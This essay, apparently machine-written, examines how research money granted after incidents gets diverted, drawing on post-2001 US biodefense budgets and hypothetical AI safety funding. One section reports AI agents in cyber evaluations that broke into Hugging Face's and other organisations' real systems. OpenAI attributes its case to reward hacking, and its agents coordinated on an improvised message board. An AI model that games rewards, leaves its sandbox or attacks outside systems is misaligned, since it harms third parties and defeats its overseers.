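# Diversion of research money after incidents, from biodefense to AI

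## What diversion means and how money moves from an incident to a laboratory

After a disaster or a near miss, governments and companies often find money for research on the hazard. Incident money is money they grant or reassign because of one harmful event. Diversion means spending incident money mainly on something other than the hazard that justified it. The main precedent is American biodefense after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the question of diversion now arises for artificial intelligence.

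Suppose an AI system causes serious harm and a legislature votes $12 million "for AI safety". A university group that studies why models depart from their instructions could apply for the money. So could a firm that secures government networks, a team that filters fake images, or a laboratory that trains stronger models, arguing that they make fewer mistakes. All of them could fairly describe their work as AI safety, so officials, reviewers and researchers choose among them after the vote, in steps that get far less attention.

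### Four kinds of work that can carry the name

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. One typical project examines the inside of a trained model. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, asked for such work in 2023. The Computing Community Consortium's *Webinar on NSF Proposal Solicitation* repeats the request for methods of inspecting a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour that researchers would miss if they looked only at its inputs and outputs.

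AI security is protection against misuse of AI, theft of models, and attacks by or on AI systems. A typical project might build tools for managing AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks on their own. The tools would let a government office see which agents are running on its network, limit each one to the access its job requires, and shut it off. House Republicans proposed federal help with this task in November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

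Content moderation means finding harmful or unlawful material and removing or labelling it, whether a person posted it or a model generated it. A typical product is a classifier that flags faked photographs of real people. Capabilities research is research that mainly makes AI systems able to do more, for example a training method that lets a model write longer programs without losing track. Researchers disagree about where the borders between these kinds of work lie, and some projects belong to two of them.

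### The incidents of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents on isolated virtual computers, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

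OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training began to leave one another messages on an improvised board. OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary cause, saying that the agents were trying to cheat on their tasks by looking for solutions elsewhere. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks they discussed on the board during the incident came from a set that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

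Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents, and the company disclosed its own role on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had commissioned the analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July.

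OpenAI's disclosure prompted a rival, Anthropic, to start searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Anthropic published the result a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that ended in unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In one case Anthropic's model Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The test instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

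### From the event to the researcher's project

The hypothetical $12 million passes through five stages, and its use can change at each: the event, the law that names a purpose, the agency, the agency's call for proposals, and the researcher's project.

At the event, the diagnosis can change. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded its breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, so the breach could justify a grant in either field. Anthropic judged its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and settings around the model. If so, the first remedy is better test environments and closer monitoring of them. Both companies were judging their own failures, and the outside review of OpenAI covered a single week. Still, a legislator who wanted money for either network security or alignment could quote one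 of the companies accurately.

Legislators then write the purpose into a law, usually starting from an existing proposal, which an incident can make more urgent. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that the breach underscored the urgency of the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that tests AI models (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). His bill to establish the centre in law had cleared the House science committee in June, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

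The wording of a bill's purpose also affects which research it can fund. At the same June session, the committee approved a bill for a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte said it would give them what they need "to develop safe and trustworthy AI", a purpose broad enough to cover nearly any academic work on AI. Much also depends on which committee writes the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying that month against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

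#### Authorization and appropriation

In the United States, a federal programme usually depends on two laws. An authorization sets up or continues the programme and often gives a spending level for it, and an appropriation provides the money. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* that Congress may fund an authorized programme at a lower level or not at all, even where the authorizing law calls for "not less than" a certain amount. Congress can also appropriate money for something it has never authorized, because House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, require authorization to come first.

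These figures can differ widely, as they do for Obernolte's centre. He thought it needed about $100 million a year. His bill would authorize $20 million, and Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. A headline could use any of the three figures, but the centre could spend only the money Congress had appropriated.

The budget timetable can also delay the money. After an emergency, Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation, which an agency can usually start to commit at once. Otherwise, agencies must wait for the annual spending bills to get new money, and when those are late, Congress passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding. Most stopgap laws forbid agencies to start new programmes, according to *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022). The one President Trump signed on 3 September 2026 held most programmes at their fiscal 2026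 levels until 11 December (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026).

#### Inside the agency

Congress typically gives an agency a lump sum for each budget account. Committee reports give more detailed instructions, which agencies tend to follow although they are not binding. Within an account, officials can generally move money from one activity to another without a new law. Budget specialists call this reprogramming, as opposed to a transfer, which moves money between accounts and needs legal authority. Budget Counsel (2016) reproduces the official definitions. Some moves also need the consent of the department's secretary or the White House budget office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations*.

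Appropriators know this and try to hold agencies to the stated purpose. For the fiscal 2027 health, labour and education bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats every item with its own dollar figure, in the act or in a committee report, as a separate programme. Each agency must submit a spending plan within 45 days of enactment and justify later changes in detail. If Congress wrote "$12 million for alignment research" into such a bill, that would be an earmark, which is an instruction to spend a sum on a named purpose. Officials would have to explain any departure from it. A broader phrase, such as "$12 million for AI safety", would give them much more freedom over what to fund.

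The agency can also change. Obernolte's centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His bill would have renamed it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. By November 2026 it was instead the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still on $10 million a year. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to the White House (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The new names do not prove that the work changed, but they do mean that money voted for "the centre" in one year may reach an office with different instructions in the next.

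#### The call and the project

The agency's programme officers now write a call for proposals. The National Science Foundation's (NSF) February 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, shows how this step works, although it followed no particular incident. It was a genuine AI safety research programme, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as philanthropic partners. It defined its subject as any system with embedded machine-learning components, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF 23-562) Webinar* (2023). That definition covers both chatbots and the controllers of warehouse robots, so a robotics group could apply in good faith.

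The researchers come last, deciding what to propose and, once they have the grant, what to do. NSF spent $10.9 million on 11 projects under the call. One of them, according to ExecutiveGov, is a framework for reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward) that combines perception with formal specifications of what the system should do. Readers can rarely tell from a title and abstract whether the call prompted a project like this or the team had already planned it.

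### Four ways for the books to mislead

Besides diversion, three other terms describe what can happen to research budgets when new money arrives. Displacement means that other research loses money to the new priority. Relabelling means describing existing work in the terms of the new priority without changing its content. Fungibility is how easily a recipient of earmarked money can cut its own spending on the same purpose and use the savings elsewhere.

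An imaginary agency illustrates the differences. Before the incident, it spends $4 million a year on alignment research, $16 million on network security and $14 million on robotics. After the incident, the legislature gives it the $12 million, this time specifically for alignment research.

| What happens ($ million a year) | Alignment | Network security | Robotics | Alignment as the agency reports it |
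|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 4 | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Agency follows the stated purpose | 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Diversion | 7 | 25 | 14 | 7 |
| Relabelling | 16 | 16 | 14 | 19 |
| Use of fungibility | 12 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Displacement | 16 | 16 | 2 | 16 |

In diversion, the agency spends $9 million of the $12 million on network security instead of alignment research. In relabelling, it retitles $3 million of robotics projects "safe autonomy" and counts them as alignment research, which inflates the reported total without moving any money. If the agency paid for the retitled projects out of the new money, that would also be diversion. In displacement, alignment research receives the full $12 million, but the legislature takes it from the robotics groups' budget.

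Fungibility is the hardest to see. The agency spends the whole $12 million on alignment projects, and an auditor who checks the grants finds nothing wrong. But the agency has also moved the $4 million of its own that it used to spend on alignment to network security, so alignment funding has grown by only $8 million. The same issue arises with a real gift, the $5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended to NSF for the 2023 programme. How much it added to alignment research depends on what NSF would have spent without it, which a list of awards cannot show.

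### The test for diversion

Detecting both problems therefore requires comparing actual spending with the stated purpose and with what the funder would have spent anyway. In the table's diversion case, total spending rose by $12 million, so the problem shows up only when spending is compared with the purpose. In the fungibility case, the grants match the purpose, and the missing $4 million shows up only when spending is compared with the earlier budget. "Actual spending" must mean appropriated money that an agency has committed or paid out, since an authorization may never lead to either.

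Both comparisons are hard to make in practice. Where the law specifies only "AI safety", an analyst has to work out from the event which hazard justified the money. For the Hugging Face breach, the hazards include security as well as alignment, so money for better-isolated test environments would not be a diversion. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the event, so analysts estimate it from earlier budgets, from plans that predate the event, or from similar bodies that received nothing. OpenAI attributes its tighter safeguards after July partly to the breach and "separately" to the abilities of Astra, a model it was about to release, so it is hard to tell from outside the company how much of the added effort the breach alone produced.

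Diverted money can still be well spent. The $12 million may go to a dual-purpose programme, which serves the named hazard and at least one other goal. Or the named field may lack absorptive capacity, meaning the people, laboratories and managers needed to use new money well. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that government struggles to recruit experts in testing AI models because they can easily earn more in private companies. If an agency cannot hire the people it needs, spending part of the sum on a neighbouring field may do more good than leaving it unspent.

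## Why theory expects existing agencies and fields to receive the money

Officials can unintentionally divert money provided after an incident. Several theories from political science and economics predict that most new money for a hazard will go to existing organisations, including some that work mainly on other things. The theories explain this in different ways, so they imply different remedies.

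### Ready-made proposals

One explanation comes from *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), which draws mainly on studies of universities to describe organisations with inconsistent goals, poorly understood methods and changing decision makers. In such organisations, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arise more or less independently. Each occasion resembles a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution is "somebody's product", and its owner may promote it before anyone has named a problem for it to solve.

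Cohen and colleagues also built a computer simulation, but it does not test the claim about solutions, because they replaced individual solutions with a single number, 0.6, for the fraction of effort that produces results. The simulation has ten decision makers, ten decisions and twenty problems. At each step, every decision maker works on the available decision nearest completion, and the program assigns each problem to a decision in much the same way. Legislators might act similarly after a disaster, putting their effort into the bill closest to passing.

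In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon applied the idea to the American federal government. He drew on 247 interviews, according to SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He reduced the four streams to three: problems, policies and politics. When these briefly come together, a "policy window" opens and a proposal can reach the government's agenda. In extracts on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon describes researchers, congressional staff and budget officials trying out ideas on one another for years, over lunch, in papers and at hearings. Some promote a solution to keep their jobs or enlarge their units.

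An incident makes a hazard urgent for a few weeks or months, which is too little time to design a programme. Legislators therefore take up a proposal that somebody has already drafted and defended, and the organisations named in it receive the money. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, found in 2004 that many of the aviation security measures adopted after September 11 came from debates over two earlier airliner losses, Pan Am 103 and TWA 800. Obernolte's bill for a federal AI testing centre, which cleared committee before the Hugging Face breach, is an example of a proposal that was ready before an incident.

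The weakness of Kingdon's framework is that almost any adopted policy looks, afterwards, like a meeting of three streams. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this criticism and Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis's attempt to answer it by proposing measurable conditions for success. For instance, a proposal does better if it is technically feasible, fits prevailing values and has an acceptable cost. An agency that already runs a similar programme can usually show that its proposal meets these conditions more easily than a new group can.

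### Budgets and jurisdictions

The economist William Niskanen proposed a more direct motive in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He argued that officials' pay, reputation and power tend to grow with their budgets, so they seek the largest budget that legislators will accept. They can often get it because they know what their services cost and the legislators do not.

In his model, legislators would pay up to *aQ − bQ²* for a quantity *Q* of services that costs *cQ + dQ²* to produce. The surplus of value over cost is greatest at *Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)*. An agency that wants the largest budget keeps expanding until the surplus is gone, at *Q = (a − c) / (b + d)*, which is twice that quantity, unless legislators stop wanting more of the service before then. An incident raises *a*, the value legislators place on a response, when they know little about its cost. Any agency with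 a plausible connection to the hazard then has a reason to ask for more money and to describe its existing work as relevant.

Critics objected that legislators can restrain agencies by comparing them, holding hearings and capping budgets. Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials care more about interesting and influential work than about size, and gain little from money they pass on to others. Niskanen later conceded that officials pursue the part of the budget they can spend at their discretion rather than the total. A research grant agency passes most of its money to universities, so its leaders may put more effort into controlling what the grants are for than into enlarging the sum, and that control makes diversion possible.

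Legislative committees have interests of their own. Signé describes Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's idea of a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who gets to decide on it. A committee that oversees network security has reason to define a break-in by AI agents as a network security problem, because the agencies it supervises would then receive the money. Advocates who define the issue differently can look for a friendlier committee, which is called venue shopping. The dispute over a special House panel on AI in November 2026 suggests that committee leaders see the risk of losing control of the issue.

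### Deadlines and spare capacity

Money can also go to existing fields even when nobody is seeking an advantage. Agencies often have to commit appropriated money by a deadline. A small field may have too few researchers to write good proposals by then, and too few independent experts to review them. An established field nearby has laboratories, trained staff and proposals that narrowly missed funding the year before, so a programme officer facing the deadline will reasonably choose groups there that are ready to start.

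This mechanism depends on how quickly the money is spent. If the same sum were spread over ten years, universities could train new researchers, and the named field could absorb more of it. How long the problem lasts depends on how fast scientists change subject when the money changes, which economists have tried to measure.

### Precise and vague instructions

Legislators who foresee diversion can earmark the money, but money is fungible, so an agency can respond by withdrawing its own money from the same purpose. It cannot withdraw more than it was already spending, so fungibility is a serious problem in established fields with large budgets but a minor one in neglected fields.

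Vague wording sets no such limit because it lets the agency and its applicants choose how to use the money. Legislators who disagree about what went wrong can still vote for the same broad phrase, which is one reason such phrases pass. Kingdon's framework deals with this kind of ambiguity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as having more than one way of thinking about the same problem.

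In AI policy, large companies help decide which way prevails. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues (2025) that calls them "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote a problem, offer their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. The public has less influence. Schiff (2024), which Signé also cites, found that social media discussion of AI drew lawmakers' attention when it concerned economic effects but not when it concerned ethics. Public alarm about an AI incident could therefore lead to funding without determining how it is spent.

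### An illustration with $1 billion

The following figures are invented, but they show how the mechanisms combine. After an AI incident, a legislature provides $1 billion. Half of it reaches research, and the rest pays for repairs, equipment and enforcement. Of the research money, 60 per cent reaches AI safety programmes. Of that, 40 per cent reaches alignment research:

$1,000 million × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = $120 million

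The agency then cuts its own alignment spending by $50 million, so the field gains a net $70 million, or 7 per cent of the headline figure. The table shows the net gain when one share changes and everything else, including the $50 million cut, stays the same.

| Share that changes | Starting value | Net gain if 10 points lower ($ million) | Net gain if 10 points higher ($ million) | Net gain at 100% ($ million) |
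|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total that reaches research | 50% | 46 | 94 | 190 |
| Research money that reaches AI safety programmes | 60% | 50 | 90 | 150 |
| AI safety money that reaches alignment | 40% | 40 | 100 | 250 |

The share of AI safety money that reaches alignment matters most, because it is the smallest of the three. A change of ten percentage points in that share moves $30 million. If the share fell to one-sixth, alignment grants would come to $50 million, and the agency's cut would cancel them out. Removing the cut would raise the net gain only from $70 million to $120 million. Legislators who have time to fix only one thing should therefore define alignment research in the law rather than address fungibility. The ranking could change with other starting figures, and the shares may not be independent in practice.

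If the law provided for repairs as well as research, the half that paid for repairs went where legislators intended, so it would be wrong to call the other $880 million diverted. The agency might find even the $120 million hard to spend. The National Science Foundation's 2023 programme on safe learning systems supported 11 projects at about $1 million each. At that rate, the agency would need about 120 fundable projects.

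### The case for focusing events and established agencies

All this may underrate what a disaster can change. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly forces a problem onto the agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrated on a place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The Hugging Face breach fits this definition reasonably well, but the earlier break-ins by Anthropic's model fit badly because nobody noticed them for up to three months. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) revises the concept for long crises, and that version may suit a series of AI incidents better.

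*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field and can mobilise interest groups. According to a course summary from MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland thinks events favour groups that want change because greater attention brings harsher judgements of current policy, groups in power have little time to present the event in a favourable light, and advocacy groups gain members and campaign harder. A sudden disaster is a good opportunity to break a policy monopoly that depends on controlling how people see an issue.

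Incidents can lead to new institutions. Within about ten weeks of September 11, the United States created the Transportation Security Administration, whose central task was airport and airline security. The Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003, is a weaker example because Congress assembled it largely from 22 existing agencies and offices.

Oil spills also show how hard it is to separate the theories. According to Birkland, the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The spill clearly mattered, but it did so by freeing legislation that Congress had long been considering, as Kingdon would expect. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had less concrete results, because its effects were harder to see and nuclear politics was already polarised. Most AI incidents so far have also left few visible victims.

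The kind of experts already in the field also affects who receives the money. Birkland argues that differences between policy communities help to explain why groups respond differently to different disasters. Earthquake policy, for example, centres on reducing damage from the next earthquake. Alignment researchers would be more likely to receive incident money if they had already organised and had a costed programme ready.

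An established agency's existing staff, reviewers and accounts are also a good argument for giving it the money, because a new office must acquire them before it can make sound grants. Suppose the established agency would put 40 per cent of an AI safety budget into alignment and a new office 80 per cent. The established agency would still do as much for alignment if its alignment grants achieved twice as much per dollar. That is plausible for the first year or two, but much less so over ten years, by which time the new office should have learned the work.

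### Would a warning shot change anything?

People who worry about AI catastrophe have argued for years about the related question of whether to rely on a "warning shot", an incident that reveals a danger before the worst has happened. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against relying on one in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (posted as So8res, 2022).

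Soares used COVID-19 as his test case. After the pandemic, governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities such as spreading more easily. He wrote that they kept funding dangerous work but did not put serious money into work that might help. This should have been easier than acting on AI, because the research is often publicly funded and few people have an economic interest in it. AI has enormous commercial forces behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He concluded that governments that had failed to act on gain-of-function research would also fail to act on AI.

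He considered the reply that AI may need only modest government action, a view he said he did not really understand. Another reply was that sensible advisers might be more senior by the time of an AI crisis. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that such advisers have much effect.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that COVID-19 is only one example and that governments can fail at an easy task and still manage a harder one. He put the chance of sane government action on advanced AI at perhaps 10 per cent. Another critic, commenting on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed strong government responses to other dangers, including the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and Soviet nuclear weapons left over from the Cold War. Rob Bensinger defended Soares, arguing that controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments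 have yet achieved, which, if true, makes those successes weak evidence that governments could do it.

Soares's argument, however, is much stronger for bans than for research grants. A ban on AI development would cost powerful companies a great deal, whereas a research programme mainly has to compete with other spending, though it can still lose. One participant in the forum discussion recalled that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's Build Back Better plan. Supporters had enough influence to get the money onto the agenda but not enough to protect it from competing interests. Another participant pointed out that smaller sums seemed to have survived.

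Two alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, thought Soares had chosen the wrong audience. They hoped that a warning shot would change how AI companies behave, and Shah expected it to bring more work on alignment. In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, though no new law required it. This lends their view some support, but checking old tests is a much smaller change than moving a research budget.

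Thomas Larsen, another participant, guessed that there was about an 80 per cent chance that a warning shot would lead society to devote more resources to alignment and be more cautious about capabilities. He also expected OpenAI, which he estimated had roughly 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers, to move most of its resources to alignment. Oliver Habryka disputed the figure of 30 and offered to bet against the forecast. They disagreed partly about who counts as an alignment researcher, and any attempt to measure diversion in AI will face the same difficulty.

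Jacob Cannell suggested that a frightening demonstration of AI could lead to something worse than inaction by persuading officials to pay for capabilities research. Similarly, when physicists warned Western governments that nuclear weapons were feasible, the governments built them faster. Eli Lifland thought an incident could instead help alignment researchers, even if it did not closely resemble the danger they fear, provided they had a plan ready when it frightened people. Some money might then be diverted to alignment from work on whatever hazard caused the incident.

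Differences in interpretation underlie these disagreements. The writer Gwern, quoted in the discussion of *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see proof of a general danger where another sees a small bug with an easy fix. The post argues that an incident persuades mainly those who have already worked out what it would mean. This extends Kingdon's point about prepared proposals to beliefs, and it favours whichever field has its explanation ready first.

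### What the spending record could refute

These theories are useful only if budget data could contradict them. Most of them predict that existing organisations will do well, so finding that they did would not show which theory is right, and more detailed evidence is needed.

| Theory | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made proposals | Funded programmes closely match bills and budget requests from before the event | Most of the money goes to programmes that nobody had proposed |
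| Budget-seeking agencies | Agencies with weak links to the hazard also claim a share | Only agencies with direct responsibility ask for money |
| Limited capacity | The named field's share starts low and rises as it gains researchers | The share stays low after the field has grown |
| Fungibility | The agency's own spending on the purpose falls below its earlier trend | That spending stays on trend |
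| Vague purposes | Broadly worded sums drift further from the hazard than narrow ones | Wording makes no difference |
| Focusing events | New offices or budget lines appear and last | Attention rises, but only old programmes grow |
| Soares's argument | Spending on the hazard soon returns to its earlier path | A large increase lasts for years |

The theory of ready-made proposals is probably the easiest to test, because bills and budget requests have dates. An analyst can compare a funded programme with its earlier drafts to see how much the event changed it. Fungibility is harder to test, since a single year's cut may have nothing to do with the new money.

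Soares was writing chiefly about whether governments would restrain dangerous research, so a lasting rise in alignment grants would count against his pessimism about funding but not against his doubts about restraint. A new office is weak evidence for the focusing-event theory until someone has checked where its staff and grants came from. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, was formed largely from existing agencies.

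## Budget accounts of American biodefense after 2001

A few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Within two years the federal government had roughly quadrupled its annual spending on defence against biological weapons. Several groups of analysts added up the money, but budgets show which programmes received it and not what it bought.

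### The rise after the anthrax letters

The most useful annual series for the early years is *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. It covers military as well as civilian programmes. Project BioShield, a ten-year fund for buying vaccines and drugs against an attack, is listed separately because Congress paid for it in a few large lumps.

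| Fiscal year | Total without BioShield ($ million) | BioShield ($ million) | NIH ($ million) | NIH share of total without BioShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,327 | 0 | 53 | 4% |
| 2002 | 4,970 | 0 | 290 | 6% |
| 2003 | 5,604 | 0 | 1,553 | 28% |
| 2004 | 6,321 | 885 | 1,822 | 29% |
| 2005 | 7,040 | 2,469 | 1,743 | 25% |
| 2006 | 6,722 | 0 | 1,689 | 25% |
| 2007 (estimate) | 6,222 | 0 | 1,636 | 26% |
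| 2008 (request) | 6,770 | 0 | 1,629 | 24% |

Fiscal 2002 began in October 2001, just as the anthrax letters were arriving. Little of that year's biodefense money went to research. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received $2.3 billion, mainly for state and local health departments, the national stockpile of medicines, and smallpox vaccine. The Postal Service, which had carried the letters, received $587 million.

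President Bush asked for $1.748 billion for NIH's bioterrorism work in fiscal 2003, up from $274 million in fiscal 2002, according to *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Nearly all of the requested money was for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), then led by Anthony Fauci. The request would have raised the institute's whole budget by $1.5 billion, to $4 billion, the largest single increase for any institute in NIH's history, according to Fauci (2002), in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health*. NIH's bioterrorism money would have grown by almost the same amount, so the request apparently left little extra for the institute's other work.

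NIH received $1.553 billion for biodefense in fiscal 2003, but almost half paid for buildings and security. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists $373 million for laboratories at universities and other outside institutions and $370 million for NIH's own facilities and security. Another $123 million went to scaling up production of a new anthrax vaccine, which left $687 million for research. In fiscal 2004, research spending more than doubled to $1.629 billion. This pattern is roughly what the theory of limited capacity predicts, since construction can use a large sum before scientists have written their proposals. It also has an innocent explanation, because nobody can safely study these pathogens without suitable laboratories.

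### How "Billions for Biodefense" built its totals

The most often quoted figures come from a series of annual articles formerly titled "Billions for Biodefense". In the tenth, *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013), Sell and Watson put civilian biodefense funding at $78.8 billion for fiscal 2001 to 2014. The 2014 figure was only a request, so spending through fiscal 2013 came to about $72.1 billion.

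The analysts reviewed nine agencies' published budgets and asked officials about anything missing. They counted programmes that were devoted to biodefense or had significant biodefense goals. They excluded general disaster programmes that did not mention biodefense in their mission or description, money solely for pandemic influenza, and equipment that only soldiers would use. These rules partly explain why their total for fiscal 2001 to 2005, $24.4 billion, is lower than the Center's $28.6 billion, which includes more military spending as well as Postal Service spending.

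Bookkeeping changes also affected the totals. Training money for the National Guard's civil support teams, which respond to attacks and other disasters, rose from $38 million in fiscal 2012 to $164 million in fiscal 2013, largely because the Pentagon had moved other units into the same budget line. Sell and Watson warned that several agencies had merged biodefense programmes with other work, which made funding appear higher than it was. The Department of Homeland Security could not give them complete data.

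Some later writers have mistaken the total for research spending. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* calls about $79 billion an investment in "civilian biodefense research", although the sum includes hospital grants, stockpiled medicines and air monitoring. In the Center's more detailed accounts for fiscal 2001 to 2008, research and development, including laboratories, accounted for $20.1 billion of $48.3 billion, or just over 40 per cent.

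### The split between single-purpose and dual-purpose programmes

Sell and Watson also classed programmes as either solely biodefense or dual-purpose. Solely biodefense programmes dealt entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians. One example was BioWatch, a network that samples the air in American cities for dangerous organisms. Dual-purpose programmes had at least one major part that concerned biodefense, though for some it was the secondary goal.

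| Fiscal year | Total ($ million) | Dual-purpose ($ million) | Solely biodefense ($ million) | Solely biodefense, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 24,373 | 18,018 | 6,355 | 26% |
| 2006 | 5,840 | 5,169 | 671 | 11% |
| 2007 | 5,486 | 4,840 | 646 | 12% |
| 2008 | 5,455 | 4,841 | 615 | 11% |
| 2009 | 8,176 | 5,392 | 2,783 | 34% |
| 2010 | 5,654 | 5,219 | 435 | 8% |
| 2011 | 5,734 | 5,176 | 558 | 10% |
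| 2012 | 5,560 | 5,081 | 478 | 9% |
| 2013 (estimate) | 5,857 | 5,340 | 517 | 9% |
| 2014 (request) | 6,693 | 5,858 | 835 | 12% |

For fiscal 2014, $5.86 billion of the $6.69 billion was for dual-purpose programmes and $835 million was for biodefense alone. Earlier articles in the series published similar splits. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2011-FY2012*, Franco and Sell gave $5.78 billion for dual-purpose programmes and $637.6 million for biodefense alone in the fiscal 2012 budget. A year later they gave $4.96 billion and $574.2 million for fiscal 2013. Sell and Watson then revised those figures to the ones in the table.

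The high shares in 2001–2005 and 2009 come from BioShield, which accounts for $5.8 billion of the $13.9 billion in the solely biodefense column. Without it, that column's share over the whole period falls from 18 to 11 per cent. One construction project similarly distorts the dual-purpose column. The fiscal 2014 request included money to build the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory for animal diseases, and this raised dual-purpose funding at the Department of Homeland Security by about $700 million. Without that increase, the government-wide dual-purpose total would have fallen.

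The analysts sorted whole programmes by their stated goals and did not examine individual grants or purchases, so the split does not show that nearly nine-tenths of biodefense money went to something else. NIAID's biodefense programme, at about $1.3 billion a year from fiscal 2010, counts entirely as dual-purpose because it paid for basic work on infection and immunity as well as for drugs and vaccines. If the institute had spent a full year's money on anthrax drugs without changing the programme's goals, the dual-purpose figure would have been the same.

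In other entries, too, the label is a poor guide to the work. By this method, the Department of Health and Human Services spent nothing solely on biodefense in fiscal 2012, although NIAID, which is part of the department, spent $1.3 billion on biodefense and emerging diseases. The Pentagon's programme of medical defences against biological weapons also counts as dual-purpose, although the $642 million requested for it in fiscal 2014 was hardly diverted from biodefense.

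Some programmes also had two declared purposes from the beginning. In 2003 NIH awarded $350 million over five years to eight university-based centres for biodefense and emerging infectious diseases. Choi reported in *New biodefense research grants allocated* that the centres would study both bioterrorism agents and natural infections such as West Nile virus. A grant for West Nile virus research at one of these centres therefore fell within the programme's stated purposes. A critic who called it diversion would have to show that Congress had wanted something narrower.

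Money devoted solely to biodefense is not necessarily well spent. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) criticized the government for spending millions of dollars a year on detecting pathogens in the environment even when the security value was questionable. BioWatch, which does this kind of detection, is solely biodefense in Sell and Watson's accounts. The commission, chaired by the former politicians Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge, thought hospitals were far more neglected.

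### The money that left Project BioShield

Diversion is easier to detect in BioShield's accounts, because the program had a narrow purpose and its records list individual purchases. The Congressional Research Service (2012) reported that Congress had appropriated $5.593 billion for fiscal 2004 to 2013 and later removed $2.078 billion of it. The health department had committed about $2.6 billion to countermeasures.

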